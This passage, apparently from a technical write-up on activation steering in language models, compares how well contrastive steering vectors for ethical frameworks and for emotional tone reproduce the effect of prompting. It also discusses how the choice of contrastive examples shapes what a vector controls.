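At its natural length, this vector recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect. A random vector as long as the original framework vectors did about as well, because disturbing the model that much lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. At higher strengths, steering along d recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect within the limits on quality loss, while a random vector of similar length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the natural length, steering recovered just under half of the effect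 in Llama and Qwen, but quality fell too far, and in OLMo every answer ran to the length limit.

Xu and Sun also tried a separate vector for each dilemma, computed as the difference between the model's hidden states on that dilemma under the two framework instructions. This worked no better than the averaged vector, so averaging over dilemmas wasn't the limitation.

They also replaced the last prompt token's hidden state at every layer with the state it has under a framework instruction. This reproduced the model's prediction for the first word of the answer, but hardly any of the instruction's effect on the rest, probably because the model keeps attending to the instruction's words throughout the answer. The neutral prompt doesn't contain those words, and changing one token's state doesn't supply them.

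### Optimistic and pessimistic tones

The test would be of little use if every pair of vectors failed it, so Xu and Sun repeated it with instructions to use an optimistic or a pessimistic tone. The cosine between the two tone vectors ranged from 0.2 to 0.5, so d accounted for 25% to 40% of their squared length. The table shows the average specificity at α = 1 and α = 2.

| Vectors | α | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
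|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical frameworks | 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ethical frameworks | 2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones | 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

At α = 2, the tone vectors reached the margin in all three models and recovered 28% to 41% of the effect of asking for the tone. Both judges agreed that the vectors had passed.

The framework vectors did much worse, but the table doesn't show that they are equivalent at these strengths. Only one of the six framework results, Llama at α = 1, was low and precise enough to count as equivalent. Four were inconclusive, and OLMo's 0.14 was above the margin. In that last result, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector more than the utilitarian one, and the text quality fell below the limit.

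Tone may also be an easier case because an answer can't easily be optimistic and pessimistic at once, so raising one score tends to lower the other. Kantian and utilitarian reasons can easily appear in the same answer. Testing more pairs of compatible concepts, such as an economic and a legal perspective, would show whether the size of the shared part or the compatibility of the concepts matters more.

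The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the frameworks' poor result. Xu and Sun tried 24 combinations of model, layer and strength, and only one, with Llama at layer 26, reached the margin. Its specificity was 0.09, and the neighbouring layers they tried fell short. But all the experiments used English dilemmas and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and those outside the main setting used only eight dilemmas. Trained interventions such as RePS might also separate the frameworks better, since they learn from the answers.

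### Choosing the contrastive examples

Xu and Sun suggest that a vector controls whatever differs between the two sets of examples used to build it, regardless of what it is called. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a clear case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. Llama 3.2 1B never identified contradictions, such as the one between "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They built a vector from the difference between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Adding it to the contradictory cases raised accuracy to 100%, which looked like better reasoning. But the right and wrong cases also differed in their answer labels, and the vector mostly pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". On inferences the model already classified correctly, adding the vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.

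An unbalanced choice of topics can do similar harm. In an experiment on ten AxBench concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that group's direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

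The texts without the concept matter as much as the texts with it. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a vector for "calm" built by contrast with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, will largely be a vector for positive feeling. They instead pair each concept with a named opposite, such as calm with anxious, and have a language model write a story for each, using the same characters and setting. This removes differences in topic, but the vector still contains everything that separates calm people from anxious people.

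The same reasoning applies to objects such as balloons. What follows is an inference from these results, and nobody has tested it. Suppose that, compared with ordinary answers, texts about balloons shift the average hidden state by o + f + b, where o comes from describing an everyday object, f from things that fly, and b from balloons alone. For kites, the shift is o + f + k. The difference of means for "balloon" then depends on the other set:

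| Texts without the concept | Vector for "balloon" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary answers to instructions | o + f + b |
| Sentences about various other objects | f + b |
| Sentences about kites | b − k |

AxBench is close to the first row. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to include the concept even if that made the text less coherent, so their vectors may contain a general tendency to bring in an unrelated subject. Rodríguez and colleagues used the second kind of contrast, with OneSeC sentences about other concepts. At least for a difference of means, this should cancel the features common to sentences about objects, but not those that balloons share with kites.

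The kite contrast is the most precise, but subtracting b − k to negate balloons adds kites, so it is unsuitable when the user wants neither. The vector is also shorter than the others, so it may need a higher strength.

If the vectors for "balloon" and "kite" use the same set of texts without the concept, d is half the difference between the balloon and kite averages, (b − k)/2, whichever set is used. Choosing sentences about other objects only makes s smaller, by removing o. At α = 1, the specificity should therefore be about the same for both choices, but the vectors built against other objects should cause less of a generic shift. If all the vectors are scaled to the same length, those built against other objects should also have higher specificity, because more of their length is in d. One could test both predictions by building the two pairs of vectors and scoring every steered text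 for balloons, kites and objects in general.
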